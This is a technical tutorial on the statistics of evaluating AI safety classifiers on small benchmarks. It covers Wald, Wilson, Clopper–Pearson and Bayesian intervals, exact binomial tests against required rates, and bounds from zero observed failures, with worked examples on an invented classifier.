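# Evaluating safety classifiers on a few hundred items: confidence intervals, exact tests and correction for multiple comparisons

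## The numbers a safety-classifier benchmark produces

A safety classifier is a model that labels a prompt (the text a user sends to an AI system) or a response (the text the system returns) as harmful or benign. Developers also call it a guardrail model, because they usually install it as a filter around a larger language model. The filter blocks prompts labelled harmful before they reach the larger model and responses labelled harmful before they reach the user. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) described filtering as the most widely used defence in production.

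A safety classifier can fail by letting harmful text through or by blocking harmless text. To measure both failures, an evaluator runs the classifier on a benchmark, a set of items that people have already labelled, and counts how often the two sets of labels agree. Papers usually report the results as percentages, which don't show how few items were tested. Many safety benchmarks hold a few hundred items, and at that size a different choice of prompts can shift a score by several points. Confidence intervals, exact tests and corrections for multiple comparisons are the standard tools for working out what conclusions such a score can support.

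### Why the test sets are small

Expert labels take a lot of work. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 450 one-sentence prompts to test whether chat models refuse harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. They ran five model set-ups on all 450, and three authors labelled the responses by hand, with two labels for each. This required 4,500 judgements, plus discussions to settle disagreements. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) covers jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. Three experts labelled each of 200 prompt–response pairs and agreed about 95% of the time, so even careful labels contain some error.

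Harmful prompts are also rare in real traffic. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) takes prevalence figures from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, where about 5 queries in 10,000 concerned self-harm and about 6 in 100 concerned sexual content. At the self-harm rate, someone would have to read around 240,000 queries to find 120 relevant ones. Benchmark authors therefore write harmful prompts themselves, generate them with a language model or copy them from older benchmarks, and then have to check each one.

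Benchmarks then split their items by category. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) offers 313 forbidden prompts in six categories with at least 50 in each, which is a lot for this field. XSTest has ten types of benign prompt with 25 in each, and *aiXamine* (2025), a test suite that reuses XSTest, lists its harmful prompts under eight categories. *TukaBench* (2026) includes AfriJail, a set of 343 prompts that reflect African contexts. Nearly 59% fall under physical harm or fraud and deception, while economic harm has three prompts, partly because of the annotation budget. A classifier that misses one of those three scores 67% on the category.

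| Benchmark | Items | Categories | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 benign and 200 harmful prompts | ten benign types of 25; eight harmful types | Röttger and colleagues |
| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful and 100 benign behaviours | ten, so ten harmful behaviours each on average | Chao and colleagues |
| StrongREJECT | 313 harmful prompts | six, with at least 50 each | *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* |
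| AfriJail | 343 harmful prompts | ten, the smallest with 3 | *TukaBench* |
| HarmBench | 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of them with images | four functional groups of 200, 100, 100 and 110; seven subject categories | Mazeika and colleagues |

(A "behaviour" here is a description of a task, such as writing a phishing email, that a tester tries to get a model to carry out.)

Evaluators often end up with fewer items than the published total. Mazeika and colleagues reserve 100 of their 510 behaviours for tuning, which leaves 410 for testing. *REACT* (2026), on controlling the reasoning of language models, drops 40 StrongREJECT prompts used to develop its method and tests on the other 273. Evaluators studying one particular harm have even fewer items. For example, *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reviews prompts that request malicious code, and only the malware and hacking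 items among JailbreakBench's 100 harmful behaviours fall within its scope.

Researchers built most of these sets to test chat models. The prompts come with labels, though, so they can serve for testing classifiers too.

### One classifier, 300 prompts

Take an invented benchmark of 300 prompts, 120 harmful and 180 benign according to its expert labels. Classifier A, also invented, flags 108 of the harmful prompts and 9 of the benign ones, where "flags" means "labels as harmful". A confusion matrix sets out all four possible outcomes:

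| | A flags | A does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 108 true positives | 12 false negatives | 120 |
| Benign | 9 false positives | 171 true negatives | 180 |
| Total | 117 | 183 | 300 |

Three rates can be calculated from this table. The definitions of recall and precision are standard, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives them in the same form.

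- Recall is the share of truly harmful items that the classifier flags: 108/120 = 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of truly benign items that the classifier flags: 9/180 = 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful: 108/117 = 92.3%.

Each rate has its own denominator, and none of them is 300. The certainty of a rate depends on the number of items in its denominator. In Anglin's example of 2,000 texts, 300 of which are positive, recall is estimated from only the 300 positive texts.

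The denominators 120 and 180 were fixed before any classifier was run, but the 117 depends on Classifier A's output and would be different for another classifier. Precision also depends on the 120-to-180 mix, and would fall if harmful prompts were rarer, even with recall and the false-positive rate unchanged.

Accuracy is the share of all 300 items that the classifier labels correctly, here (108 + 171)/300 = 93%. It is a poor guide to safety, since a classifier that never flags anything would score 60% on this benchmark. In a real comparison, Chao and colleagues tested six automatic methods of deciding whether a response is harmful. They used 300 items, made up of their 200 labelled pairs and 100 benign examples from XSTest. Llama Guard, an early safety classifier from Meta, agreed with the expert labels on 72.0% of the items and had a false-positive rate of 9.0%, but it missed 60.9% of the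 harmful items. The published rates fit a split of 110 harmful and 190 benign items to within rounding, so Llama Guard probably missed 67 of the 110.

The harm rate describes a chat system rather than a classifier. It is the share of the system's responses to a set of test prompts that a judge finds harmful. Suppose a developer sends the same 300 prompts to a chat system and collects one response to each. An automated judge, which is a language model used to decide whether a response is harmful, labels 36 of them harmful. The harm rate is 36/300 = 12%, with all 300 responses in the denominator. Any mistakes the judge makes carry over into this figure.

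### From counts to claims

In the comparison by Chao and colleagues, the two best judges, Llama-3-70B and GPT-4, agreed with the experts on 272 (90.7%) and 271 (90.3%) of the 300 items. Calling one judge better than the other means making a claim about items outside the set, which requires an assumption about how the 300 items were chosen.

The usual assumption treats the items as independent draws from a much wider population. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, builds a whole framework for language-model evaluation on it. Under this assumption Classifier A has a true recall, p, which is the share it would flag of all the harmful prompts in the population, and 108/120 is an estimate of p. The number of flags among n harmful prompts follows the binomial distribution:

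P(k flags) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. Using the observed 0.90 for p and 120 for n gives √(0.9 × 0.1/120) = 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points. An evaluator who mistakenly used 300 for n would get 1.7 points and think the estimate considerably more precise than it is.

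A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, using a procedure designed to capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The 95% describes the procedure, not any single interval. If the true recall is 0.90 and a thousand teams each draw their own 120 harmful prompts, they would get different intervals, and about 950 of those should contain 0.90. No team could tell from its own data whether its interval was one of the other 50. Coverage is how often a procedure's intervals contain the true value, and it can differ from the stated level. In Anglin's simulations, some common procedures had coverage far below 95%.

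A test starts with a null hypothesis, a specific claim about the true value that an evaluator tries to reject. Suppose a classifier flags 9 out of 10 harmful prompts, and the evaluator wants to rule out that it does no better than a coin toss. The null hypothesis is that the true recall is 0.5. If it were, the chance of 9 or more flags would be (10 + 1)/1,024, or about 0.011. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, evaluators reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is 0.05 or less. A p-value of 0.011 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 1.1% chance of being true, because the calculation assumes that it is true.

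Power is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when a particular alternative is true. In the ten-prompt test, 8 flags would give a p-value of 0.055, which is just too high to reject the null hypothesis, so the evaluator needs at least 9. A classifier with a true recall of 0.8, clearly better than a coin flip, reaches that number in only 38% of samples. With 20 prompts the evaluator needs 15 flags, and the same classifier reaches that number 80% of the time. A failure to reject is therefore weak evidence for the null hypothesis if the test had low power. Miller recommends calculating power to learn whether an evaluation can test the hypothesis of interest.

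All of this accounts only for random sampling error, and real benchmarks are rarely random samples. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 7.0% chose their items purely by random sampling, while 12.3% took whatever data was readily accessible. If a benchmark over-represents some kinds of harm, as AfriJail does on purpose, a larger sample of the same kind will give a narrower interval around the same skewed figure. Yu and colleagues suggest writing "observed frequency" or "empirical rate" where papers now write "probability", which seems sensible. It is also doubtful that benchmark items are independent. Röttger and colleagues made XSTest's harmful prompts by minimally editing the benign ones, and related items carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones.

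Attackers are a harder problem because they respond to the defence. Someone who wants to get past Classifier A will look for the 10% of prompts it misses and send more of those, rather than drawing prompts at random, and no confidence interval corrects for that. Chao and colleagues make the related point that attacks prepared against an undefended model give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate against a defended one.

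### How often papers report uncertainty

Arawjo (2026) opens *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* with the claim that only 16% of over 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics. The figure comes from Bean and colleagues, who searched 46,114 articles in the proceedings of leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, the latest from 2024, and selected the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. A team of 29 experts then coded each article. In 16.0% of them, or about 71 papers, the authors used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

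The 16% figure covers language-model benchmarks of every kind, 8.1% of them on alignment, and excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Two reviewers coded the same paper in 46 cases, and their agreement across all the questions averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The true share could easily differ from 16%, but hardly by enough to make statistical reporting the norm.

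Yu and colleagues examined 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or wholly on the proportion of items in one of two classes, such as harmful or harmless. These proportions typically appear without intervals, although 198 of the 210 benchmark papers acknowledge uncertainty somewhere, usually in a disclaimer. Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative. Arawjo cites proposed guidelines from the Canadian AI Safety Institute and NIST, the US standards agency, under which evaluators would quantify uncertainty with confidence intervals.

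*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training chat models to resist attacks spread over several turns of conversation, with HarmBench and XSTest among its tests. Its main table gives percentages without confidence intervals and marks the best value in each column in bold. For one of the two base models, the two lowest refusal rates on XSTest are 8.0% and 8.4%, a difference of one prompt out of the 250 benign prompts in XSTest.

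## Confidence intervals for recall, false-positive rate and harm rate

Recall, the false-positive rate and the harm rate are all proportions of a fixed number of items, so the same formulas work for all three. The examples here are Classifier A's recall (108/120) and false-positive rate (9/180) and the chat system's harm rate (36/300). Categories are much smaller, so suppose also that one category contains 20 of the harmful prompts and Classifier A flags 19 of them.

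As before, p is the true proportion and k is the number of flags (or harmful responses) among n items, so the observed proportion is p̂ = k/n. For a 95% interval, z is 1.96, because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean.

### Intervals from the normal distribution

By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. The Wald interval, the one most textbooks teach first, relies on this and takes the observed proportion plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

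p̂ ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For 108/120, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points and the 95% Wald interval runs from 84.6% to 95.4%. The interval's weakness is that its standard error is only an estimate. The true standard error depends on the unknown p, so the Wald formula uses p̂ instead.

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids this substitution. For every candidate value of p, it checks whether p̂ lies within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that the candidate value implies. The interval consists of all the candidates that pass. At its two ends the distance is exactly 1.96 standard errors:

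(p̂ − p)² = z² × p(1 − p)/n

This is a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the limits:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For 108/120, or 90%, the limits are 83.3% and 94.2%. Each limit is 1.96 standard errors from 90%, using the standard error that would apply if the true recall equalled that limit. That standard error is 3.4 points at 83.3% and 2.1 points at 94.2%, so the interval extends 6.7 points below the estimate and 4.2 points above it.

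The midpoint of the Wilson interval is (k + z²/2)/(n + z²). Since z² is close to 4, this is nearly the proportion an evaluator would get after adding four imaginary items, two flagged and two not. The Agresti–Coull interval turns this into a shortcut by adding the four items and then applying the Wald formula:

p̃ ± z × √(p̃(1 − p̃)/(n + 4)), where p̃ = (k + 2)/(n + 4)

For Classifier A, p̃ is 110/124 and the interval runs from 83.1% to 94.3%. The number of imaginary items can differ from four. *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (2025) compares adding one to eight extra observations to the Wilson method to find the best number.

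### Exact and Bayesian intervals

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower limit is the value of p at which k or more flags would have a probability of exactly 2.5%, and its upper limit is the value at which k or fewer would have that probability:

Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.025, summed from i = k to n for the lower limit and from i = 0 to k for the upper

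For a measured recall of 108/120, the 95% confidence limits are 83.2% and 94.7%. Whatever the true recall is, the lower limit is above it in at most 2.5% of samples and the upper limit is below it in at most 2.5%, so the interval contains the true recall in at least 95% of samples. Statisticians therefore call the interval exact.

*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) gives the solutions to these sums as quantiles of beta distributions, a family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters. The lower limit is the 2.5% quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1), and the upper limit is the 97.5% quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k). Most statistical software can calculate both.

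Bayesian intervals also come from beta distributions, but the reasoning behind them is different. The evaluator starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which values of p are plausible before any data arrive. With a Beta(a, b) prior, seeing k flags in n items changes the distribution to Beta(k + a, n − k + b), called the posterior. The interval runs from its 2.5% quantile to its 97.5% quantile. Two priors are common:

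- The uniform prior, with a = b = 1, treats every value of p as equally plausible.
- The Jeffreys prior, with a = b = ½, puts more weight near 0 and 1.

For 108/120, the Jeffreys interval takes both limits from Beta(108.5, 12.5). The Clopper–Pearson interval is slightly wider because it takes its lower limit from Beta(108, 13) and its upper limit from Beta(109, 12). A Bayesian interval such as Jeffreys is called a credible interval, and p has a 95% probability of lying inside it, given the prior and the data. That probability statement doesn't apply to a confidence interval from a single data set, but researchers can measure the coverage of both kinds by simulation.

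### The percentile bootstrap

Bootstrapping estimates the confidence interval by resampling instead of using a formula. A computer draws 120 prompts at random with replacement from the 120 harmful prompts, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates recall. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

The bootstrap is useful for statistics with no simple standard error, such as the F1 score in a later section, but it adds almost nothing for a proportion. When 108 of 120 prompts are flagged, each draw has a 90% chance of picking a flagged prompt, so the number of flags in a resample follows a binomial distribution with p = 0.90. The standard deviation of the resampled recalls is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), the same standard error that the Wald formula uses. With enough resamples, the bootstrap interval is 84.2% to 95.0%.

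### The intervals compared

| 95% interval | 108/120 (recall) | 9/180 (false-positive rate) | 36/300 (harm rate) | 19/20 (recall in one category) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 84.6–95.4% | 1.8–8.2% | 8.3–15.7% | 85.4–104.6% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 84.2–95.0% | 2.2–8.3% | 8.3–15.7% | 85.0–100.0% |
| Wilson | 83.3–94.2% | 2.7–9.2% | 8.8–16.2% | 76.4–99.1% |
| Agresti–Coull | 83.1–94.3% | 2.6–9.4% | 8.8–16.2% | 74.3–100.7% |
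| Clopper–Pearson | 83.2–94.7% | 2.3–9.3% | 8.5–16.2% | 75.1–99.9% |
| Jeffreys prior | 83.7–94.4% | 2.5–8.9% | 8.7–16.0% | 78.9–99.5% |
| Uniform prior | 83.3–94.2% | 2.7–9.2% | 8.8–16.2% | 76.2–98.8% |

For the three larger counts, the methods give limits within about 1.5 percentage points of each other. For 19/20, the lower limits differ by as much as 11 points. An evaluator who used the Wald interval would report that recall in this category is at least 85%, although the data are compatible with a recall of 77%. The Wald and Agresti–Coull intervals for 19/20 also extend past 100%, the highest possible recall, and evaluators usually cut them off there.

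### Why the Wald interval fails near 0 and 1

The estimated standard error shrinks as the estimate approaches 0 or 1. With 20 prompts it is 8.9 points at a score of 16/20, 4.9 points at 19/20 and zero at 20/20. A classifier that flags all 20 prompts therefore gets a Wald interval from 100% to 100%, as if there were no uncertainty left. (The next section covers what such a perfect score really shows.)

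If the true recall is 95%, a classifier flags all 20 prompts in 0.95^20 = 36% of samples, and the interval from each of those samples misses the true value. Intervals at some lower counts also miss it, which brings coverage to 63.9%. Anglin estimated coverage by simulation at 66% for 20 prompts and 40% for 10. The percentile bootstrap does no better (66% and 38%), because resampling a sample with no failures always gives another sample with no failures.

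Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals* that the Wald interval extends below 0 or above 1 when p̂ is less than 1/(1 + n/z²) away from 0 or 1, but not equal to either. When p̂ is exactly 0 or 1, the interval has zero width. The upper limit exceeds 1 for scores of 17 to 19 on a 20-item test and 117 to 119 on a 120-item test. They found these problems in published results from a 20-question test of tool use, where the intervals for GPT-4, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B either went outside the range from 0 to 1 or had zero width.

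Larger samples reduce the problem but don't remove it. With 120 harmful prompts and a true recall of 95%, the Wald interval covers the true value in 93.5% of samples. The whole interval lies above the true recall in 5.7% of samples and below it in only 0.7%. Anglin found the same imbalance in the percentile bootstrap, whose misses at high true values mostly came from a lower limit that was too high. For a safety classifier, errors in this direction are worse because they make the filter look better than it is.

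### Why no interval covers exactly 95%

A classifier can flag anywhere from 0 to 120 of the 120 prompts, so each method can produce only 121 different intervals. For a given true recall, the coverage is the total probability of the counts whose intervals contain that recall. If the true recall is again 95%, the Wilson interval contains it when the classifier flags between 110 and 118 prompts, which has a probability of 94.6%. Including 109 as well would raise the coverage to 96.7%, and including 119 instead would raise it to 95.9%, so no choice gives exactly 95%.

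The Clopper–Pearson interval computed from a count of 109 contains the true rate, which brings the method's coverage to 96.7%. Its coverage is never below 95%, because the interval has at most a 2.5% chance of lying entirely above the true rate and at most a 2.5% chance of lying entirely below it. The Wilson interval has no such limits, and its coverage is sometimes above 95% and sometimes below.

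Coverage also jumps as the number of prompts changes. With a true recall of 95%, the Wald interval covers the true value 94.7% of the time for 58 prompts but 79.8% of the time for 59. Coverage drops because a score of 57/58 has a lower limit of 94.9%, just below the true value, while 58/59 has a lower limit of 95.01%, just above it. Scores with exactly one miss are common enough that excluding the true value from their interval lowers coverage by about 15 points. Thulin cites Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) as concluding that such erratic coverage makes the Wald interval unsuitable for general use, and lists them among those who recommend the Wilson, Jeffreys or Agresti–Coull intervals as defaults.

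### What the simulations found

Three recent studies measured the coverage of these methods on simulated data, where the researcher sets the true value.

Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1. For each one, they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items) and built intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%. In small samples, the Wald and bootstrap intervals contained the true accuracy much less often than their stated level, and Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. Only the Wilson and uniform-prior intervals had coverage close to the stated level at every size. The simulation favoured the uniform-prior interval because the accuracies were drawn from the prior it assumes. When they were drawn from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, though this effect faded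 quickly as the sample size grew.

Anglin used conditions closer to a safety classifier's, with true values of 50% to 95% and samples of 10 to 250. At high true values and fewer than 50 items, Wald coverage was often below 90% and sometimes 60% or less. The Wilson interval's lowest coverage was about 89%, at 11 items and a true value of 95%, and the Agresti–Coull interval's coverage never fell below 92.5%. Clopper–Pearson coverage stayed at 95% or above, as the method guarantees. Anglin also improved the bootstrap by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before resampling, which raised coverage to about 95%. Adding two of each could overcorrect, with coverage as low as 25% in some small samples.

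Arawjo simulated more extreme rates, using twelve true pass rates from 2% to 98%, up to 100 items, and 2,000 data sets for each combination.

| 95% interval | Average coverage | Lowest coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18.2 points |
| Percentile bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 18.3 points |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 20.9 points |
| Jeffreys prior | 95.6% | 89.0% | 20.2 points |
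| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 points |

Seven of the twelve simulated pass rates lie within 10 points of 0 or 100%, which lowers the Wald interval's average coverage. Arawjo also drew small samples from real language models' results on large benchmarks and used the full benchmark score as the true value. On those samples, the Wald interval's coverage averaged 90.6% overall and 94.9% with 100 items, compared with 91.3% with 100 items in the simulations. The simulations are probably the better guide for a safety classifier, because a useful classifier has a recall near 100% and a false-positive rate near zero.

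More elaborate bootstraps did little better on yes-or-no data. A bias-corrected version averaged 82.4% and a smoothed version 84.9%. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items.

### Miller's advice and the reply

Miller recommends that evaluators report a standard error with every score and calculate the 95% interval as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For yes-or-no results this is essentially the Wald interval. Miller argues that the central limit theorem applies to any evaluation whose scores have finite variance and which has "a large number of questions", so the bootstrap is unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. Miller doesn't say how large that number must be. The paper illustrates the advice with invented results for benchmarks that include two with 5,000 and 2,500 questions but also HumanEval, a coding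 test with 164.

Bowyer and colleagues accept the method for benchmarks with thousands of items. But they point out that evaluators increasingly work with small, specialised sets, and that even a large benchmark often splits into small parts that each need their own interval. They add that the Wilson and Bayesian intervals are just as easy to compute and no worse on large samples, so evaluators can use them for samples of any size.

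Their title warns against the normal approximation "with fewer than a few hundred datapoints", but their simulations for a single proportion stop at 100 items, where the coverage of all the methods was already approaching the stated level. An example from Anglin shows how much the difference between the Wald and Wilson intervals depends on sample size. At a recall of 88% on 300 positive texts, the Wald interval is 84.3–91.7% and the Wilson interval is 83.8–91.2%, half a percentage point lower at each end. At the same recall on 30 texts, the Wald interval is 76.3–99.6% and the Wilson interval is 71.9–95.5%, about four points lower at each end.

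Miller's formula therefore causes little error in the interval for the harm rate of 36/300, where it also differs from Wilson by half a point, but it causes serious error in a category of 20 prompts. Bowyer and colleagues' approach is more practical, because an evaluator who always uses the Wilson interval never has to decide whether a sample is large enough for the Wald interval. The two papers largely agree on the bootstrap. Miller considers it unnecessary for an ordinary proportion, and Bowyer and colleagues show that it is also inaccurate on small samples.

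### Guaranteed or average coverage

The remaining choice is between the Clopper–Pearson interval, which guarantees at least 95% coverage for every true rate, and intervals such as Wilson's, whose coverage is close to 95% on average.

The argument for guaranteed coverage is that a classifier has only one true recall. If the Wilson interval has 93% coverage at that recall, the evaluator gets 93% coverage, even if the average across possible recalls is higher. Thulin notes that some regulators require exact intervals for this reason. Thulin also argues that the binomial distribution is unusual because researchers can often be sure it describes their data accurately.

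The argument for Clopper–Pearson's guaranteed coverage is weaker for AI benchmarks, because the guarantee depends on random sampling, which few benchmarks use. With 120 prompts and a true recall of 95%, the Wilson interval's coverage is 0.4 percentage points below its nominal level. An unrepresentative set of prompts could easily reduce coverage by more than that, and Clopper–Pearson does not protect against this.

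The guarantee comes with a wider interval. Thulin shows that the Clopper–Pearson interval is wider than the Wilson, Agresti–Coull and Jeffreys intervals by about 1/n on average, which is 0.8 points for 120 prompts. For a recall of 90% and an interval 10 points wide, Anglin calculates that an evaluator needs 145 harmful prompts with the Agresti–Coull method. Thulin's formula gives 158 for Clopper–Pearson, so experts would have to label 13 more prompts. Shorter exact intervals exist, but they have odd properties. The shortest, the Blyth–Still–Casella interval, can produce a 90% interval that extends outside the 95% interval for the same data.

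The Wilson interval is the best default for a table of results, where readers want a fair picture of the uncertainty in many rates. Arawjo recommends it for yes-or-no results, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson or a Bayesian interval. Anglin prefers Agresti–Coull because it is simpler to calculate. That is reasonable for work by hand, but Agresti–Coull intervals are wider than Wilson intervals in small categories.

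Clopper–Pearson suits claims that other people will rely on, such as a statement to a regulator or a customer that recall is at least 83%. If overstating recall would have serious consequences, an extra percentage point of width is acceptable. The interval also agrees with the exact binomial test, the usual way to check a classifier against a required rate, so an evaluator can report both without contradiction.

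A Bayesian interval makes sense when a decision-maker wants a direct probability, such as the chance that recall exceeds 85%. The evaluator should then state the prior. With a uniform prior, the interval is almost identical to Wilson's for all three of the larger counts, but in very small samples the prior can mislead. Suppose the true false-positive rate is 2% and the evaluator tests 10 benign prompts. Even one false positive gives an interval that starts at 2.3%, above the true rate, so the interval covers the true rate only when there are no false positives, which happens in 82% of samples. In Arawjo's simulations, the Bayesian interval's worst-case coverage was 81%.

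Evaluators should choose an interval method before they run the classifier. Someone who chose after seeing the counts could report a lower limit for Classifier A's recall from 83.1% to 84.6%. If the target were 84%, the choice of method would decide whether the classifier appeared to meet it.

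## Testing against a required rate, and what zero failures shows

A safety classifier often has to meet a required rate before a developer installs it, for example recall above 85%. Classifier A flagged 108 of 120 harmful prompts, or 90%, but a classifier with a true recall of 85% would sometimes score at least that well by luck. The exact binomial test calculates how often this would happen. It uses binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation, so it is valid for samples of any size.

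### The test step by step

The evaluator first writes down the requirement, here that recall is above 85%. The null hypothesis is that recall is 85% or lower, so the classifier counts as inadequate until the data show otherwise.

The evaluator then chooses a one-sided or two-sided test. A one-sided test treats only a high number of flags as evidence against the null hypothesis. A two-sided test also looks for surprisingly low numbers, and splits the 5% error allowance into 2.5% for each direction. A one-sided test suits a requirement, which has a direction, but the evaluator must choose it before seeing the results. If the true recall is exactly 85%, an evaluator who sees the score first and then runs a one-sided test in the direction it falls from 85% would wrongly report a difference in 7.4% of samples.

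The last step is to add up the probabilities of the observed count and all higher counts, assuming a true recall of 85%:

P(108 or more flags) = Σ C(120, i) × 0.85^i × 0.15^(120 − i), summed from i = 108 to 120

The first three terms are 0.033, 0.020 and 0.012, the rest shrink quickly, and the total is 0.075. This is above 0.05, so the result does not show that recall is above 85%. The calculation uses 85% because a lower recall would make 108 or more flags even less likely. With 109 flags the p-value would be 0.042, so a classifier has to flag at least 109 of the 120 prompts (90.8%) to show that its recall is above 85%.

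For a false-positive rate, lower counts are better, so the test adds the probabilities of the observed count and every lower count. If the requirement is a rate below 10%, the null hypothesis is a rate of 10% or more. At a rate of exactly 10%, the probability of 9 or fewer false positives among 180 benign prompts is 0.012, so Classifier A passes.

### How often a good classifier passes

A classifier with a true recall of 90% meets the requirement, but it flags 109 or more of 120 prompts in only 45.6% of samples, so it is more likely to fail the test than to pass. Classifier A's failure is therefore weak evidence that its recall is too low.

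A classifier is much more likely to pass the test when its true recall exceeds the requirement by a wide margin. One with a true recall of 95% passes 98% of the time. To give the classifier with 90% recall an 80% chance of passing, the evaluator would need roughly 300 harmful prompts.

### Why the unsafe case belongs in the null hypothesis

An evaluator could instead start from the null hypothesis that the classifier is adequate, with a recall of at least 85%, and reject it only if the score is surprisingly low. The burden of proof then falls on whoever doubts the classifier, and a small sample makes it harder to show that the classifier is inadequate.

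With 20 harmful prompts, the evaluator would reject the hypothesis that the classifier is adequate only if it flagged 13 or fewer. A classifier with a true recall of 70% would pass 61% of the time. With one prompt, no result could reject the hypothesis, because even an adequate classifier may miss that prompt 15% of the time. An evaluator could therefore get a pass by collecting less data. If the null hypothesis is instead that the classifier is inadequate, a small sample makes passing harder.

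On 120 prompts, 94 or fewer flags would show that recall is below 85%, and 109 or more would show that it is above. A count from 95 to 108 shows neither. Reporting only "no significant shortfall" hides this, since even 95 flags, an observed recall of just 79%, would be reported that way.

An evaluator can use both null hypotheses if the two claims are kept separate. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (2026) uses both to judge rules for choosing between options that must not breach a set limit. To show that a rule breached the limit more often than a 5% target allowed, it tests the null hypothesis that the breach rate was 5% or less. It treats the target as met only if an exact upper bound on the rate is below 5%. If the data show neither result, the question remains undecided.

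### The same verdict from a confidence bound

The evaluator can reach the same verdict with a one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, which Thulin describes as the edge of the range of values that the one-sided binomial test doesn't reject. The one-sided 95% lower bound on recall is 84.3% for 108/120, below the requirement, and 85.3% for 109/120, above it. The bound is more useful to report because readers can also check it against a different requirement.

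The lower limit of the two-sided 95% interval is stricter, since it leaves only 2.5% in the lower tail. Classifier A would need 110 flags to pass by that limit. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, uses such a limit to decide whether an agent's pass rate meets a threshold. Its proof that false passes stay within the stated error rate relies on the Clopper–Pearson interval, although the method uses the Wilson interval in practice.

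The Wilson interval doesn't guarantee a limit on the rate of false passes. With a one-sided 95% Wilson bound, 268 items without a failure are enough to put the upper limit on the failure rate below 1%. But a classifier that fails on exactly 1% of items has a 6.8% chance of no failures in 268 items, which is more than the 5% the evaluator meant to allow.

### The mid-p variant

The exact test is usually a little stricter than its stated level. If the true recall is exactly 85%, Classifier A has a 4.2% chance of passing, because allowing 108 flags would raise that chance to 7.5% and no count lies between 108 and 109. The mid-p-value reduces this strictness by counting only half the probability of the observed result:

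mid-p = P(more flags than observed) + ½ × P(exactly the observed number)

For 108/120 this is 0.042 + 0.016 = 0.058, which is still too high to pass.

*False discovery rate controlling procedures for discrete tests* (2011) defends mid-p-values by quoting the statisticians Agresti and Gottard, who consider it more sensible to have an actual error rate close to the stated one than to use traditional exact inference. But with mid-p-values, the evaluator loses the guarantee that the actual rate won't exceed the stated one. Rubin-Delanchy, Heard and Lawson (2015), in *Meta-analysis of mid-p-values*, note that the chance of a mid-p-value at or below 5% can be as high as 10% when the null hypothesis is true.

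Tests with few failures can come close to that limit. Suppose the requirement is a failure rate below 1%. With no failures, the mid-p-value drops below 0.05 at 230 items, while the ordinary p-value does so only at 299. A classifier with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would pass the 230-item test 9.9% of the time. Rubin-Delanchy and colleagues observe that researchers often prefer the ordinary p-value in strict settings such as clinical trials, where the test's error rate must not exceed its nominal level. A safety requirement is similar, so the ordinary p-value is the better choice here.

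### What zero failures shows

A failure can be a missed harmful prompt, a false positive or a harmful response, depending on the rate in question. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent items is (1 − p)^n. The exact upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 0 failures in 100 items, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3.0%. Any higher failure rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For the category of 20 harmful prompts, a score of 20/20 gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the miss rate, or a lower bound of 86.1% on recall.

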